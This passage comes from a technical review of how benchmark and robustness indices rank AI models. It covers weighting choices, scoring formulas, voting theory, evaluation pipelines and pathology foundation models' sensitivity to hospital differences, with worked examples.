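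Adding more tasks does not always remove this instability. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, video, tables and time series. For each pair of top models, Oh checked whether the one with the better average had a lead that was more than negligible compared with the variation between datasets, won on more than 60% of the datasets, and kept its lead when the fifth of the datasets that favoured it most was removed. Between 39% and 75% of the pairs failed at least one of these checks, depending on the leaderboard.

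Two of the leaderboards contain only eight datasets, so a pair failed the third check if removing one dataset ended the leader's advantage. This happened to 32% of the pairs on the speech recognition leaderboard and 52% on the one for classifying data in tables. The check removed the dataset whose removal hurt the leader most, so removing one at random would reverse fewer pairs.

Oh also varied the number of subjects in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, from 7 to 57, and the failure rate stayed about the same. He concludes that adding similar tasks doesn't remove instability. But the three checks are almost bound to give this result, because each measures a proportion or a gap relative to the variation between tasks, and neither shrinks just because there are more tasks. A model that wins on 55% of subjects fails the second check whether there are 20 subjects or 2,000. Adding tasks does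 reduce the effect of dropping any one of them, and it reduces random error if the tasks provide independent evidence, but it can't remove genuine differences in how models rank on different kinds of task.

### Handling near-duplicate tests

An extra test of the same skill can still be useful because it measures that skill more precisely, but it causes a problem if it also increases the skill's weight. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers a simple remedy, which is to sort the tests into groups and give each group the same total weight. In the opening example, the two chat tests would share half of the index and the coding test would have the other half, so B would lead again. Someone still has to decide which tests belong together, and a supplier with a strong chat model would want "casual chat" and "customer chat" to count as two groups.

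Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, replace the groups with a calculation. Software compares the written descriptions of the benchmarks and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. Before rescaling, each benchmark's weight is:

weight = 1 ÷ (sum of the benchmark's similarities to every benchmark in the suite, including itself)

If the two chat tests have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the coding test, each chat test gets a weight of 1 ÷ 1.9 = 0.53 and the coding test gets a weight of 1. Chat then makes up 51% of the total weight instead of 67%. This is below the break-even point, so B stays ahead.

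Lin and Lin tried this on developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They listed some benchmarks several times, which added no new information. The copies shifted models by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 places under the new weights.

The benefit can reverse when developers report different benchmarks. Suppose two identical chat tests share half of the total weight, code has the other half, and one developer reports only one of the chat tests. For that developer's model, chat has a weight of 25% against 50% for code, so it counts for a third of the result instead of half. Lin and Lin therefore calculate the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks its developer reported, which removed the reversal in their tests. Neither version predicted rankings on unseen benchmarks clearly better than equal weights did. The method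 protects an index against repeated benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the resulting mix suits a particular buyer.

### Changing only the mix

A study of search methods for AI agents shows how the top-ranked method can change while every method's output stays the same. An agent may have a library of "skills", packaged instructions for particular jobs, and a search method that finds suitable ones for each request. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Family, Wrong Skill*, tested eight such methods. For each request, they marked two skills with the same general purpose, only one of which met its requirements. For example, a request might ask for a map and a list of distances, while the unsuitable skill returned only the map. A method passed if its top three results included the right skill and left out the wrong one.

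Of the 1,235 requests, 411 came from tasks in existing benchmarks and 774 from pairs the researchers constructed to ask for different kinds of evidence, such as a decision rule instead of a record of a past case. The remaining 50 concerned exact output formats. The researchers varied the weights of the two large groups. The last column below is calculated from their published scores.

| Search method | Passed, benchmark tasks | Passed, constructed pairs | Leads when constructed pairs make up |
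|---|---|---|---|
| RRF, which combines keyword rankings | 9.2% | 65.4% | less than about 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that reorders a list | 8.5% | 81.3% | about 4% to 27% |
| BGE reranker, a model that scores each skill separately | 5.6% | 89.3% | more than about 27% |

The BGE reranker leads in the published benchmark, where the constructed pairs make up 63% of requests. When Ding and colleagues removed those pairs, Qwen2.5-7B led on the remaining 461 requests. Removing any of the smaller sources did not change the leader. On the benchmark tasks, RRF and Qwen2.5-7B differ by about three requests out of 411, so chance could explain the gap. The researchers don't treat the differences between the leading scores as a reliable ranking.

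A company that wants to search a skill library for everyday tasks could therefore choose the wrong method if it relied on the headline score. It would also miss that even the best of the eight methods passed fewer than one in ten of the requests based on benchmark tasks.

### Weights inside the scoring formula

Some weights are invisible because they come from the formula. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied benchmarks that ask agents to make existing software run faster. One of these, SWE-fficiency, has 498 tasks. Each task score is the agent's speedup divided by the speedup that a human expert achieved, so 1 means that the agent matched the expert. The benchmark combines the scores with a harmonic mean:

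overall score = 498 ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ task score over all tasks)

Task scores below 0.001 count as 0.001. A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum, while a task at the minimum adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and scored the minimum on one would get 498 ÷ 1,497, or about 0.33.

For the eight agents that Chen and colleagues compared, the ten worst tasks made up 2% of the benchmark but carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight. For the agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, a single task carried a third of the weight. Raising the minimum from 0.001 to 0.5 changed the rank of six of the eight agents. The agent based on GPT-5 fell from second to fifth, and the one based on Gemini 3 Pro rose from seventh to fourth.

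A buyer may want a heavy penalty for very poor results, since it draws attention to the worst-scoring cases. But the choice of 0.001 instead of 0.5 determines how much a single very poor result counts, and few leaderboard readers would notice it. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing each task's share of the weight and using a scoring rule that matches the intended use.

A plain average also gives more influence to tests on which scores vary more. If every model scores between 95 and 97 on one test and between 40 and 90 on another, the second test largely decides the order, even though both have the same nominal weight. In the Princeton robustness score, for example, the ratio for reworded instructions probably determines most of the ranking, because most models scored near the maximum on the other two ratios.

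### Are robustness rankings more stable?

Most of this evidence concerns capability (how well models do their tasks), so it can't establish how stable a ranking by retention ratio would be. The study by Ding and colleagues comes closest to testing robustness, because some of its paired requests keep the two skills fixed and change only the requirement. But that change also changes which skill is correct, so it isn't a perturbation.

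Robustness rankings may depend even more on the mix, since Xu and colleagues found that their two benchmarks gave almost unrelated rankings by relative loss. Two unrelated rankings of their ten models would order about half of the 45 pairs differently. Changing the benchmarks' weights can reverse the order of any of those pairs in the combined score. By Sha and Zhao's formula, an equal-weight average of two unrelated rankings has a correlation of only about 0.71 with each. However, each benchmark had only 25 tasks, and random error alone can make two related rankings look unrelated.

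Ratios also create a problem that plain scores don't have. Suppose testers measure models C and D on equal numbers of chat and coding tasks.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: clean and perturbed scores | 90 and 81 | 50 and 46 |
| Chat: retention ratio | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Code: clean and perturbed scores | 30 and 15 | 80 and 48 |
| Code: retention ratio | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Ratio calculated from the combined scores | 0.80 | 0.72 |
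| Average of the two ratios | 0.70 | 0.76 |

D keeps a larger share of its performance than C on both chat and code, yet C has the better combined ratio. Combining the scores first weights each task in proportion to the model's own clean score. C's ratio therefore depends mostly on chat, where both models are steady, and D's mostly on code, where both lose more. Calculating a ratio for each kind of task first, then combining the ratios with the same weights for every model, avoids the reversal. However, each separate ratio is noisier because it is based on fewer tasks.

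### What voting theory rules out

Another approach is to ignore the scores, rank the models on each test, and combine the rankings by majority vote. This avoids having to decide whether a point on chat is worth as much as a point on code. However, voting theory shows that the majority results can form a cycle, which leaves no overall ranking. Suppose that a typo test ranks three models A, B, C, a timeout test ranks them B, C, A, and an attack test ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two tests out of three.

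The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem also affects rules other than majority voting. With at least three models, no rule can turn every possible set of test rankings into one consistent overall ranking and also meet three conditions. First, if every test ranks model A above model B, the overall ranking must do so too. Second, the overall order of A and B must depend only on how the tests rank those two. Third, no single test may always determine the result.

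Common ranking rules often break the second condition. Under the Borda rule, for example, when three models are compared, a model gets two points for each test on which it comes first, one for each second place and none for last. Suppose that A beats B on three tests and B beats A on two. If these are the only two models, A wins. If a weak model, C, is then added, and the order is A, B, C on the first three tests and B, C, A on the other two, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. Adding C makes B the winner, even though C doesn't come first on any test.

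Rofin and colleagues tested how often adding a system changes the order of two others, using results from the 30 systems on the leaderboard of GLUE, a suite of language tasks. They started with two random systems and added the rest one at a time. Under the Borda rule, a new system changed the order of the original two about eight times per run on average, while under the ordinary mean this never happened. The choice of rule also affected the winner on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, where three of the five voting rules they compared ranked a different system first than the mean did.

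Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings, so it doesn't rule out averages of scores. The mean meets all three conditions because A's average doesn't depend on C's results. But taking a mean treats scores on different tests as comparable, which is a judgement about the buyer's priorities. And if an index adjusts its scores according to which other models were tested, as CreditAudit's grades do, A's score can again depend on C's results.

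Averaging still involves a trade-off between diversity and stability. Tests that rank the models differently provide different information, but some choice of weights will reverse at least one pair of models. No change of weights can affect the ranking if every test gives the same order, but then one test would have been enough. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They found that the more the tasks in a benchmark disagreed, the more its overall ranking moved after changes that should have been irrelevant.

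Their finding describes existing benchmarks under their own measures of diversity and stability, so a carefully designed suite might do better than the trend. Their measures also count all disagreement between rankings as diversity, although some may be random error, which more careful measurement could reduce without losing information. But a robustness index that covers typos, timeouts and attacks is deliberately diverse, and its designers should expect its ranking to depend on the weights.

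### Test set-up and scoring

Two teams can rank the same models differently even when they use the same tasks and weights. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used ten models to check eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They looked at every step between the question and the final score, including the wording of the instructions, the limit on answer length and the software that extracts the answer from the model's text.

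Some of the problems were faults in how the benchmarks were run or scored. One benchmark stopped each model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it never reached an answer, and fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Another benchmark left unreadable answers out of the score. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, so it scored 100%. Its score over all 1,000 questions was 0.2%.

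Other differences came from choices between defensible methods. On one multiple-choice benchmark, testers can have a model write its answer, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Qwen3.6 therefore leads by about 40 points under the first method and trails by about 27 under the second. The researchers don't regard either method as better in general.

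Berriche and colleagues then ran all eight benchmarks with settings as uniform as the tasks allowed. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On one set of 100 computer security questions, all four models built for cybersecurity fell three to seven places. The uniform settings also involve choices, such as which language model judges the answers, so the new ranking isn't necessarily the true one. Some choices had a large effect on only a few models, while others affected nearly all of them. Different ways of extracting the answers changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3. On a task that asks models to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities, counting unreadable answers as completely wrong instead of leaving them out lowered nine models' scores by a median of 55.9 points.

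Set-up faults can distort a robustness index in ways that are hard to spot. In one of the benchmarks, a limit on answer length caused every request to GPT-5.4 to fail, and the model scored 0.3% through accidental matches in the error messages. With the limit raised, it scored 81.4%. If testers had perturbed the questions without fixing the limit, the model would probably have scored about 0.3% again, for a retention ratio near 1. A model's accuracy under perturbation may also appear to rise if typos cause it to give more garbled answers and the scoring software drops them.

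The researchers recommend that benchmark publishers release the complete procedure in a form that others can run, and report the share of invalid answers. Testers who keep the raw outputs can later apply a different scoring rule without rerunning the models. For a robustness index, they could then publish the range of ranks each model gets under several reasonable scoring rules.

### Publishing no summary score

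MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite that measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, publishes a separate result for each benchmark and no overall score. Its designers gave two reasons in their 2020 paper on the training benchmarks. Any overall score implies a set of weights, and no single set represents all users. An overall score also means less when suppliers leave out some benchmarks, which they may do legitimately, for example because a chip is meant only for certain applications.

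Both reasons apply to robustness. A bank and a games company have different mixes of tasks, and a supplier may have no results for attacks on a model that it sells only for internal use. The first reason is weaker for an index that a single company builds for its own use, because that company can state and defend its own weights, though it needs the separate results to do so. Any buyer can use the four scores in the opening example to work out which model suits its own mix of chat and code, but the two averages of 70 and 72.5 are useful only to a buyer whose mix is half and half.

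## What has pathology learned from ranking models by a robustness index?

Pathologists diagnose cancer and other diseases by examining thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain to make the cells visible. Many hospitals now scan the stained slices so that AI models can analyze them. Since 2025, researchers have ranked such models with a measure called the Robustness Index, and several groups have produced evidence on how reliable its rankings are.

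Most of the ranked models are foundation models, which learn from large collections of tissue images without needing a diagnosis for each one. A foundation model turns each tile, a small square cut from a slide, into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. Similar tiles get similar embeddings. A hospital that wants a tumour detector can train a small classifier on the embeddings, which takes far fewer labelled images than training a whole model from scratch.

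The embeddings also contain information about which hospital made the slide, because hospitals use different stains, preparation methods and scanners. In one collection of lymph node images, tiles from one Dutch hospital are noticeably more purple than tiles from another. If most of the purple training slides contain cancer and most of the others don't, a classifier can score well by treating purple as a sign of cancer, which researchers call shortcut learning. When used on new patients, that classifier would give false alarms at the first hospital and miss cancers at the second.

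### Two indices with the same name

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 tiles from five medical centres, covering five types of cancer. A simple classifier using the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99% accuracy but the type of cancer with only 83%.

They also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each tile the most common label among the tiles with the most similar embeddings (its nearest neighbours). When this classifier used Phikon-v2 embeddings and got the cancer type wrong, the nearest tile of the wrong type came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

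Their index compares two counts, taken over the 50 nearest neighbours of every tile:

original Robustness Index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

A result above 1 means that cancer type shapes the embeddings more than the centre does. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

A neighbour with the same cancer type from the same centre adds one to both counts, so it gives no indication of which similarity brought the two tiles together. PathoROB, a benchmark that all three researchers later helped Jonah Kömen and others to build, leaves these neighbours out, along with those that share neither feature. It counts only matches, which show the same type of tissue but come from a different hospital, and distractors, which show a different type of tissue but come from the same hospital:

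PathoROB Robustness Index = matches ÷ (matches + distractors)

The PathoROB index is a fraction between 0 and 1, while the original index is a ratio with no upper limit. Suppose that 30 of a tile's 50 neighbours share both features, 10 are matches, 5 are distractors and 5 share neither. The original index is 40 ÷ 35 = 1.14, and the PathoROB index is 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67. When matches and distractors are equally common, the original index is 1 and the PathoROB index is 0.5. A "Robustness Index of 0.9" is therefore ambiguous unless the index is named, because it means that hospital slightly outweighs tissue on the original scale but that tissue clearly outweighs hospital on the PathoROB scale.

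PathoROB adds up the counts for all images before it divides. Three images are enough to show the effect:

| Image | Matches | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

The index is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The first image has twice as much influence as the second because it has twice as many informative neighbours. If these two images had equal weight, the result would be the average of 0.75 and 0, or 0.375. The third image has no influence, and adding a thousand more like it would leave the index at 0.5.

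### Most images may not count

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 foundation models and found that images like the third one make up most of Camelyon, one of the PathoROB datasets. Camelyon has 20,400 tiles of tumour and normal lymph node tissue from two hospitals. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of the tiles influenced the index. The share was below a quarter for 12 of the 20 models.

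The cause is the number of neighbours that PathoROB examines. For each model, it finds the number that best predicts the tissue type, then uses the median of these numbers for all models. A tile's closest neighbours usually show the same tissue from the same hospital. They predict the tissue well, so the procedure chooses a small number. But these neighbours are neither matches nor distractors. On Camelyon, it chose 11 neighbours, of which 86% to 93% had the same tissue type and hospital as the tile. The first match or distractor was typically about the 149th neighbour.

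PathoROB's other two datasets have less of this problem. One contains four types of cancer from TCGA, a large public collection of tumour data. The other, Tolkach-ESCA, contains six types of oesophageal tissue. The procedure chose 71 neighbours for TCGA, where at least 99% of the tiles counted, and 61 for Tolkach-ESCA, where at least 67% counted.

On Camelyon, the models are scored on different sets of tiles. UNI's score of 0.11 comes from about 2,000 tiles, while CONCHv1.5's score of 0.77 comes from about 9,400. These tiles aren't a random sample, because a tile counts only if it has an unusual neighbour close by. In a separate test on 1,000 prostate biopsies, a model called PRISM scored 0.28, which suggests that the hospital outweighs the tissue, but only 101 biopsies contributed to that score. When Grisi and colleagues applied their own measure to all 1,000, the tissue outweighed the hospital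 in 71% of them.

Their measure is the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa. For each image, it looks as far as necessary to find the five nearest matches and the five nearest distractors, and compares their average distances:

margin = (distance to distractors − distance to matches) ÷ (distance to distractors + distance to matches)

If the distractors are at an average distance of 0.3 and the matches at 0.2, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A positive margin means that the tissue affects the distances more than the hospital does, and a negative margin means the opposite. Every image gets a margin, so all models are scored on the same images.

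Grisi and colleagues summarise a model by its median margin. On Camelyon, four of the 20 models had a positive median margin, which indicates that tissue dominates, but a PathoROB index below 0.5, which indicates that hospital dominates. A buyer who rejected every model with an index below 0.5 would reject these four despite their positive margins.

### What a median hides

Two models with the same median can still differ in their lower tails, meaning their worst-scoring cases. Grisi and colleagues therefore report the share of images with a margin of zero or less, and the average margin of the worst tenth. These are the results for four of the models on Camelyon:

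| Model | Median margin | Tiles at or below zero | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 |

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median score, but the hospital dominates in nearly twice as many of CONCH's tiles, and dominates more strongly in CONCH's worst tiles. Midnight-12k has a slightly better median than H-optimus-1 but a much worse tail, so ranking these two by median alone would favor the model with the more serious weaknesses.

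The worst tenth had a negative average for all 20 models on all three datasets. When Grisi and colleagues averaged each model's ranks over the datasets, no model was best on both the median and the tail. For four models, no other model did at least as well on both.

A tile with a negative margin can still be diagnosed correctly. With Hibou-L, 99.3% of the Camelyon tiles had a margin of zero or less, yet the nearest neighbours still identified tumours with 97% accuracy. Each tile had plenty of neighbours with the same tissue from the same hospital, so its nearest neighbours usually had the correct label. The danger arises when such neighbours are missing, for example because the slide comes from a new hospital, or when the training data link one hospital with one diagnosis.

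The margins could also help developers find where a model is vulnerable. If the worst tenth consisted mostly of a rare type of cancer, a developer could collect more examples of it. Grisi and colleagues suggest this use but haven't yet tested it. Their method, like both versions of the Robustness Index, requires users to specify in advance which source of variation to test. A model could be sensitive to something nobody recorded, and none of these measures would detect it.

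### Rankings on different datasets

The rankings by median margin were similar on all three datasets, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). Xu and colleagues found much weaker agreement between their two agent benchmarks. The pathology datasets each have thousands of images instead of 25 tasks, and they all test the same kind of change, a difference between hospitals. The agreement is good evidence that the ranking carries over to other tissues, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of change.

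Midnight-12k was the main exception. It ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on TCGA and Tolkach-ESCA. Its median margin on TCGA was 0.40, compared with 0.16 for the runner-up. Its developers had trained it entirely on TCGA images, which may have given it an unfair advantage on that dataset.

Grisi and colleagues investigated this with a larger version of Tolkach-ESCA that includes some TCGA cases. For each model, they measured how far away the distractors were relative to the matches, and compared this ratio between the TCGA cases and the rest. The ratio was 2.5 times as high in the TCGA cases for Midnight-12k, but at most about 1.5 times as high for any other model. For Phikon, which was also trained only on TCGA, it was 1.35 times as high, in line with the other models. Midnight-12k still ranked first without the TCGA cases, so the researchers conclude that the overlap enlarged its lead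 but didn't create it.

A hospital can't assume it would get the same benefit, because its own slides are unlikely to be in the training data. The seventh-place result on Camelyon may be more relevant to it, although Camelyon covers only one type of tissue and two hospitals.

### Evidence in favour of the index

Although the PathoROB index is missing some images, it ranks the models in nearly the same order as CRoMa, with correlations of 0.95 on Camelyon and TCGA and 0.93 on Tolkach-ESCA. Both measures also predict which models lead to shortcut learning.

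Grisi and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on a series of datasets, following a procedure from PathoROB. In the first dataset, tissue type was unrelated to hospital. They strengthened the link with each dataset until knowing the hospital was enough to identify the tissue type. The test images stayed balanced, so a classifier that relied on the hospital lost accuracy. They corrected for guessing, so with two options a fall from 60% to 50% accuracy counts as a total loss.

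The table gives the correlation between each measure and how well the models resisted these losses. The known hospitals, unlike the unseen ones, also supplied training images.

| Dataset | PathoROB index, known hospitals | CRoMa, known hospitals | PathoROB index, unseen hospitals | CRoMa, unseen hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| TCGA | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
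| Tolkach-ESCA | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The older index predicts the losses almost as well as its replacement, CRoMa, at known hospitals, and somewhat better at unseen ones on Tolkach-ESCA. The two do about equally well on Camelyon, even though the older index leaves out most of the tiles there. Since CRoMa adds little to the ranking, the reason to use it is the information it provides about individual images.

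Both measures predict less well at unseen hospitals, where a classifier can also fail for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. This matters to buyers because a hospital that buys a finished product is usually unseen. The correlations may also overstate how useful the measures are for choosing among shortlisted models. PathoROB scores on Camelyon range from 0.01 to 0.84, and a gap that wide between weak and strong models can produce a high correlation even if the order among the best few is unreliable.

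A much simpler measure would have given nearly the same ranking. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues measured how accurately a tile's hospital could be predicted from its nearest neighbours. This accuracy had a correlation of −0.95 with the PathoROB index, so models that made the hospital easier to identify tended to have a lower index.

None of these measures shows that a model is good at recognising disease. For comparison, the researchers included DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs. It scored 0.56 on the PathoROB index on Camelyon, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was the least accurate of all the models at recognising tumours.

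### Other tests of diagnostic performance

Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, compared eight foundation models on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals. They devised a measure of how tightly slides from the same hospital cluster, which agreed closely with the original Robustness Index (absolute correlation 0.89). Models with less hospital clustering tended to distinguish six types of skin tumour better.

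However, hospital clustering was only moderately linked to accuracy. It accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy between models with a simple classifier, and 35% with one that learned which parts of a slide to focus on. Virchow2 was the most accurate model with both classifiers, although three others had less hospital clustering. PLIP had the most clustering and, with the second classifier, by far the lowest accuracy. In a sample of only eight models, one such outlier can produce much of the correlation. The training and test slides came from the same two hospitals, so the study doesn't show how the models would perform at a third.

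Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) found no such link in prostate cancer. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, they tested seven models on Gleason grading, which rates how abnormal the glands look and helps doctors decide between treatment and monitoring. They trained a classifier on eight slides and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for each slide. Of the six models with published scores on the original Robustness Index, Virchow2 has the highest (1.20) and Phikon-v2 the lowest (0.74), yet both led to an accuracy of 47.2%. HistoEncoder, a model trained specifically on prostate tissue, led to the highest accuracy (59.7%), though its embeddings also made it easiest to tell which slide a tile came from.

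This is weak evidence against the index, because nine slides are too few to rank models reliably. All nine also came from the same hospital, so the test didn't involve the differences that the index measures. But the test illustrates that a model's training on the relevant tissue can matter more than how little a slide's origin affects it.

The result also depends on how testers define robustness. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, altered the images themselves, with eleven perturbations such as noise, blur, rotation and changes of stain. For each strength of perturbation, their software searched for the version that did the most damage. They then calculated a Perturbation Performance Index:

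Perturbation Performance Index = average AUC over evenly spaced strengths of the perturbation

The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random tumour image a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Models had AUCs of roughly 0.8 to 1.0 on geometric changes such as rotation and blur, 0.6 to 0.75 on changes of stain and colour, and 0.4 to 0.6 on noise and similar distortions. The last range is close to guessing, which suggests that the strongest distortions were too severe for any model to classify the images reliably.

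Phikon-v2 was among the best models by the Perturbation Performance Index, although it is near the bottom by the Robustness Index. The two results are compatible because a classifier may recognise tumours in a blurred or discoloured image even if the image's embedding also reveals which hospital it came from. Like the mean corruption error, the Perturbation Performance Index gives better scores to models that are simply more accurate.

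In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead varied the staining and scanning of real slides. They tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours, which are rare and vary widely in appearance. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were encouragingly robust, especially when the training data included a few slides with different stains.

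TITAN scored very poorly on the PathoROB index (0.015) when Grisi and colleagues tested it on prostate biopsies. It also lost more accuracy than two of the three other models in their shortcut test. Chai and colleagues studied a different tissue, but their training data also differed. Grisi and colleagues deliberately linked the hospital to the diagnosis, while Chai and colleagues added slides that made the stain a less reliable clue. A low index may therefore be a warning to choose the training slides carefully, rather than a reason to reject the model outright.

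### Raising the index by fine-tuning

If sensitivity to the hospital harms diagnosis, reducing that sensitivity should improve diagnosis. Two groups tried to reduce it in 2026 by fine-tuning existing foundation models, which means training them a little further.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, with an increase for every model. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon tiles formed groups that partly matched the hospitals and had no relation to whether the tissue contained a tumour. Afterwards, the groups partly matched the presence of a tumour and had no relation to the hospitals. None of the hospitals in that dataset had contributed to the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to new ones.

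The models also did better on other tests, but by much less. On Patho-Bench, a set of tasks that includes grading tumours, detecting mutations and predicting survival, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% increase in overall performance, but they based this figure on ranks among the 20 original and fine-tuned versions of the models. Midnight-12k, for example, rose from 15th to 5th place on gene activity because its correlation increased from 0.395 to 0.417.

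Models whose index rose more didn't always improve more on Patho-Bench. Phikon-v2's index rose by 0.34 and its Patho-Bench score by 1.7 points. GenBio-PathFM's index rose by only 0.03, but its Patho-Bench score rose by 1.8 points. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the additional training itself.

On the prostate cancer grading task in Patho-Bench, five models improved slightly and five got slightly worse. Average agreement with the reference grades was about 96 out of 100 before and after, which left little room for improvement. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure how well models maintain their performance on a diagnostic task when conditions change.

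The second study, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), points out that Filiot and colleagues didn't publish their training method, so others can't reproduce it. The study presents an open method, SPECTRA, which uses images of the same pieces of tissue under 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. The training pulls embeddings of the same spot together across stains and scanners and pushes embeddings of different spots apart. The study kept two scanners and three stains for testing.

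SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, by 0.05 to 0.37. But the researchers also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep, so they warn that these gains are probably too optimistic. The other tests are better evidence because they didn't influence that choice. On 38 slide classification tasks, the average AUC rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. Correlations for gene activity rose by 0.002 to 0.017, though the smallest gain was within the variation between training runs.

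For four of the seven models, the classifiers' confidence became a less accurate guide to how often they were right. A doctor who relies on a stated probability of cancer could be misled even if the classifier ranked the patients' slides better than before. The researchers stress that they measured the consistency of embeddings and the performance of simple classifiers, not diagnostic accuracy in a clinic.

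Accuracy also fell on a classification test built from TCGA images, in 20 of 21 comparisons and by an average of 5 points in those 20. In TCGA, each code for the source of a tissue sample corresponds to one type of cancer, so a classifier can gain accuracy by recognising the source. The fine-tuned models could be encoding less information about the source, which would be an improvement, or they could have lost useful information about the tissue. The researchers can't tell which from their experiments. Testing the same models before and after fine-tuning on slides from hospitals outside TCGA would help to settle this, because a classifier could no longer identify the cancer type by recognising a TCGA source.

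## Does a robustness score predict how a model behaves in use?

The pathology indices compare slides from real hospitals. Many other robustness indices use artificial changes, such as typos, blur and simulated timeouts, because testers can produce these easily and already know the right answers. Such an index can predict performance in use only if models that withstand artificial changes also tend to withstand natural ones.

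### Artificial defects and natural shifts

Rohan Taori and colleagues tested this on 204 image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They used blurred, noisy and attacked images, as well as unaltered photographs and video frames from new sources. One of these natural test sets was ImageNetV2, a new version of ImageNet that Recht and colleagues collected.

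To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, the researchers defined a new measure:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy expected from the model's score on the standard test

The expected accuracy comes from 78 models that had no special training for robustness. The researchers rescaled each model's accuracy on the standard test and on the shifted data with the logit function, ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)), then plotted shifted accuracy against standard accuracy and fitted a straight line. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

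In one of their examples, model A falls from 80% to 75% and model B from 90% to 76%. Suppose the line predicts a fall to 70% for A and to 81% for B. A's effective robustness is then +5 points and B's is −5, although B still gets slightly more images right. The retention ratio doesn't correct for the accuracy the line predicts. A model that falls from 80% to 70% has a ratio of 0.875, and one that falls from 90% to 81% has a ratio of 0.90, so the more accurate model looks more robust even though both are exactly on the line.

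Robustness to artificial changes was a poor guide to robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on the new photographs had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image defects and −0.05 with resistance to attacks. This may be partly because there was little to predict, since even the best of the highly accurate models beat the line by only about two points. Results on the other natural test sets were similar. Robustness to some individual defects, including changes of brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average did, but training a model on those defects didn't make it substantially more robust to new photographs.

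Effective robustness can mislead a buyer. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist attacks scored an average of 6.7 points above the accuracy predicted from their standard test results. But when networks of the same design were compared with and without this training, those with it were an average of 8.5 points less accurate on those frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference, called relative robustness, and consider training for robustness useful only if both measures are positive.

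### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary accuracy was a much better predictor. In the same study, accuracy on the standard test explained nearly all the variation between ordinary models on ImageNetV2, and between 83% and 95% on three other natural test sets. John Miller and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line" in 2021. It holds if there are a number *a* and a small margin *ε* such that, for every model:

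|probit(standard accuracy) − *a* × probit(shifted accuracy)| ≤ *ε*

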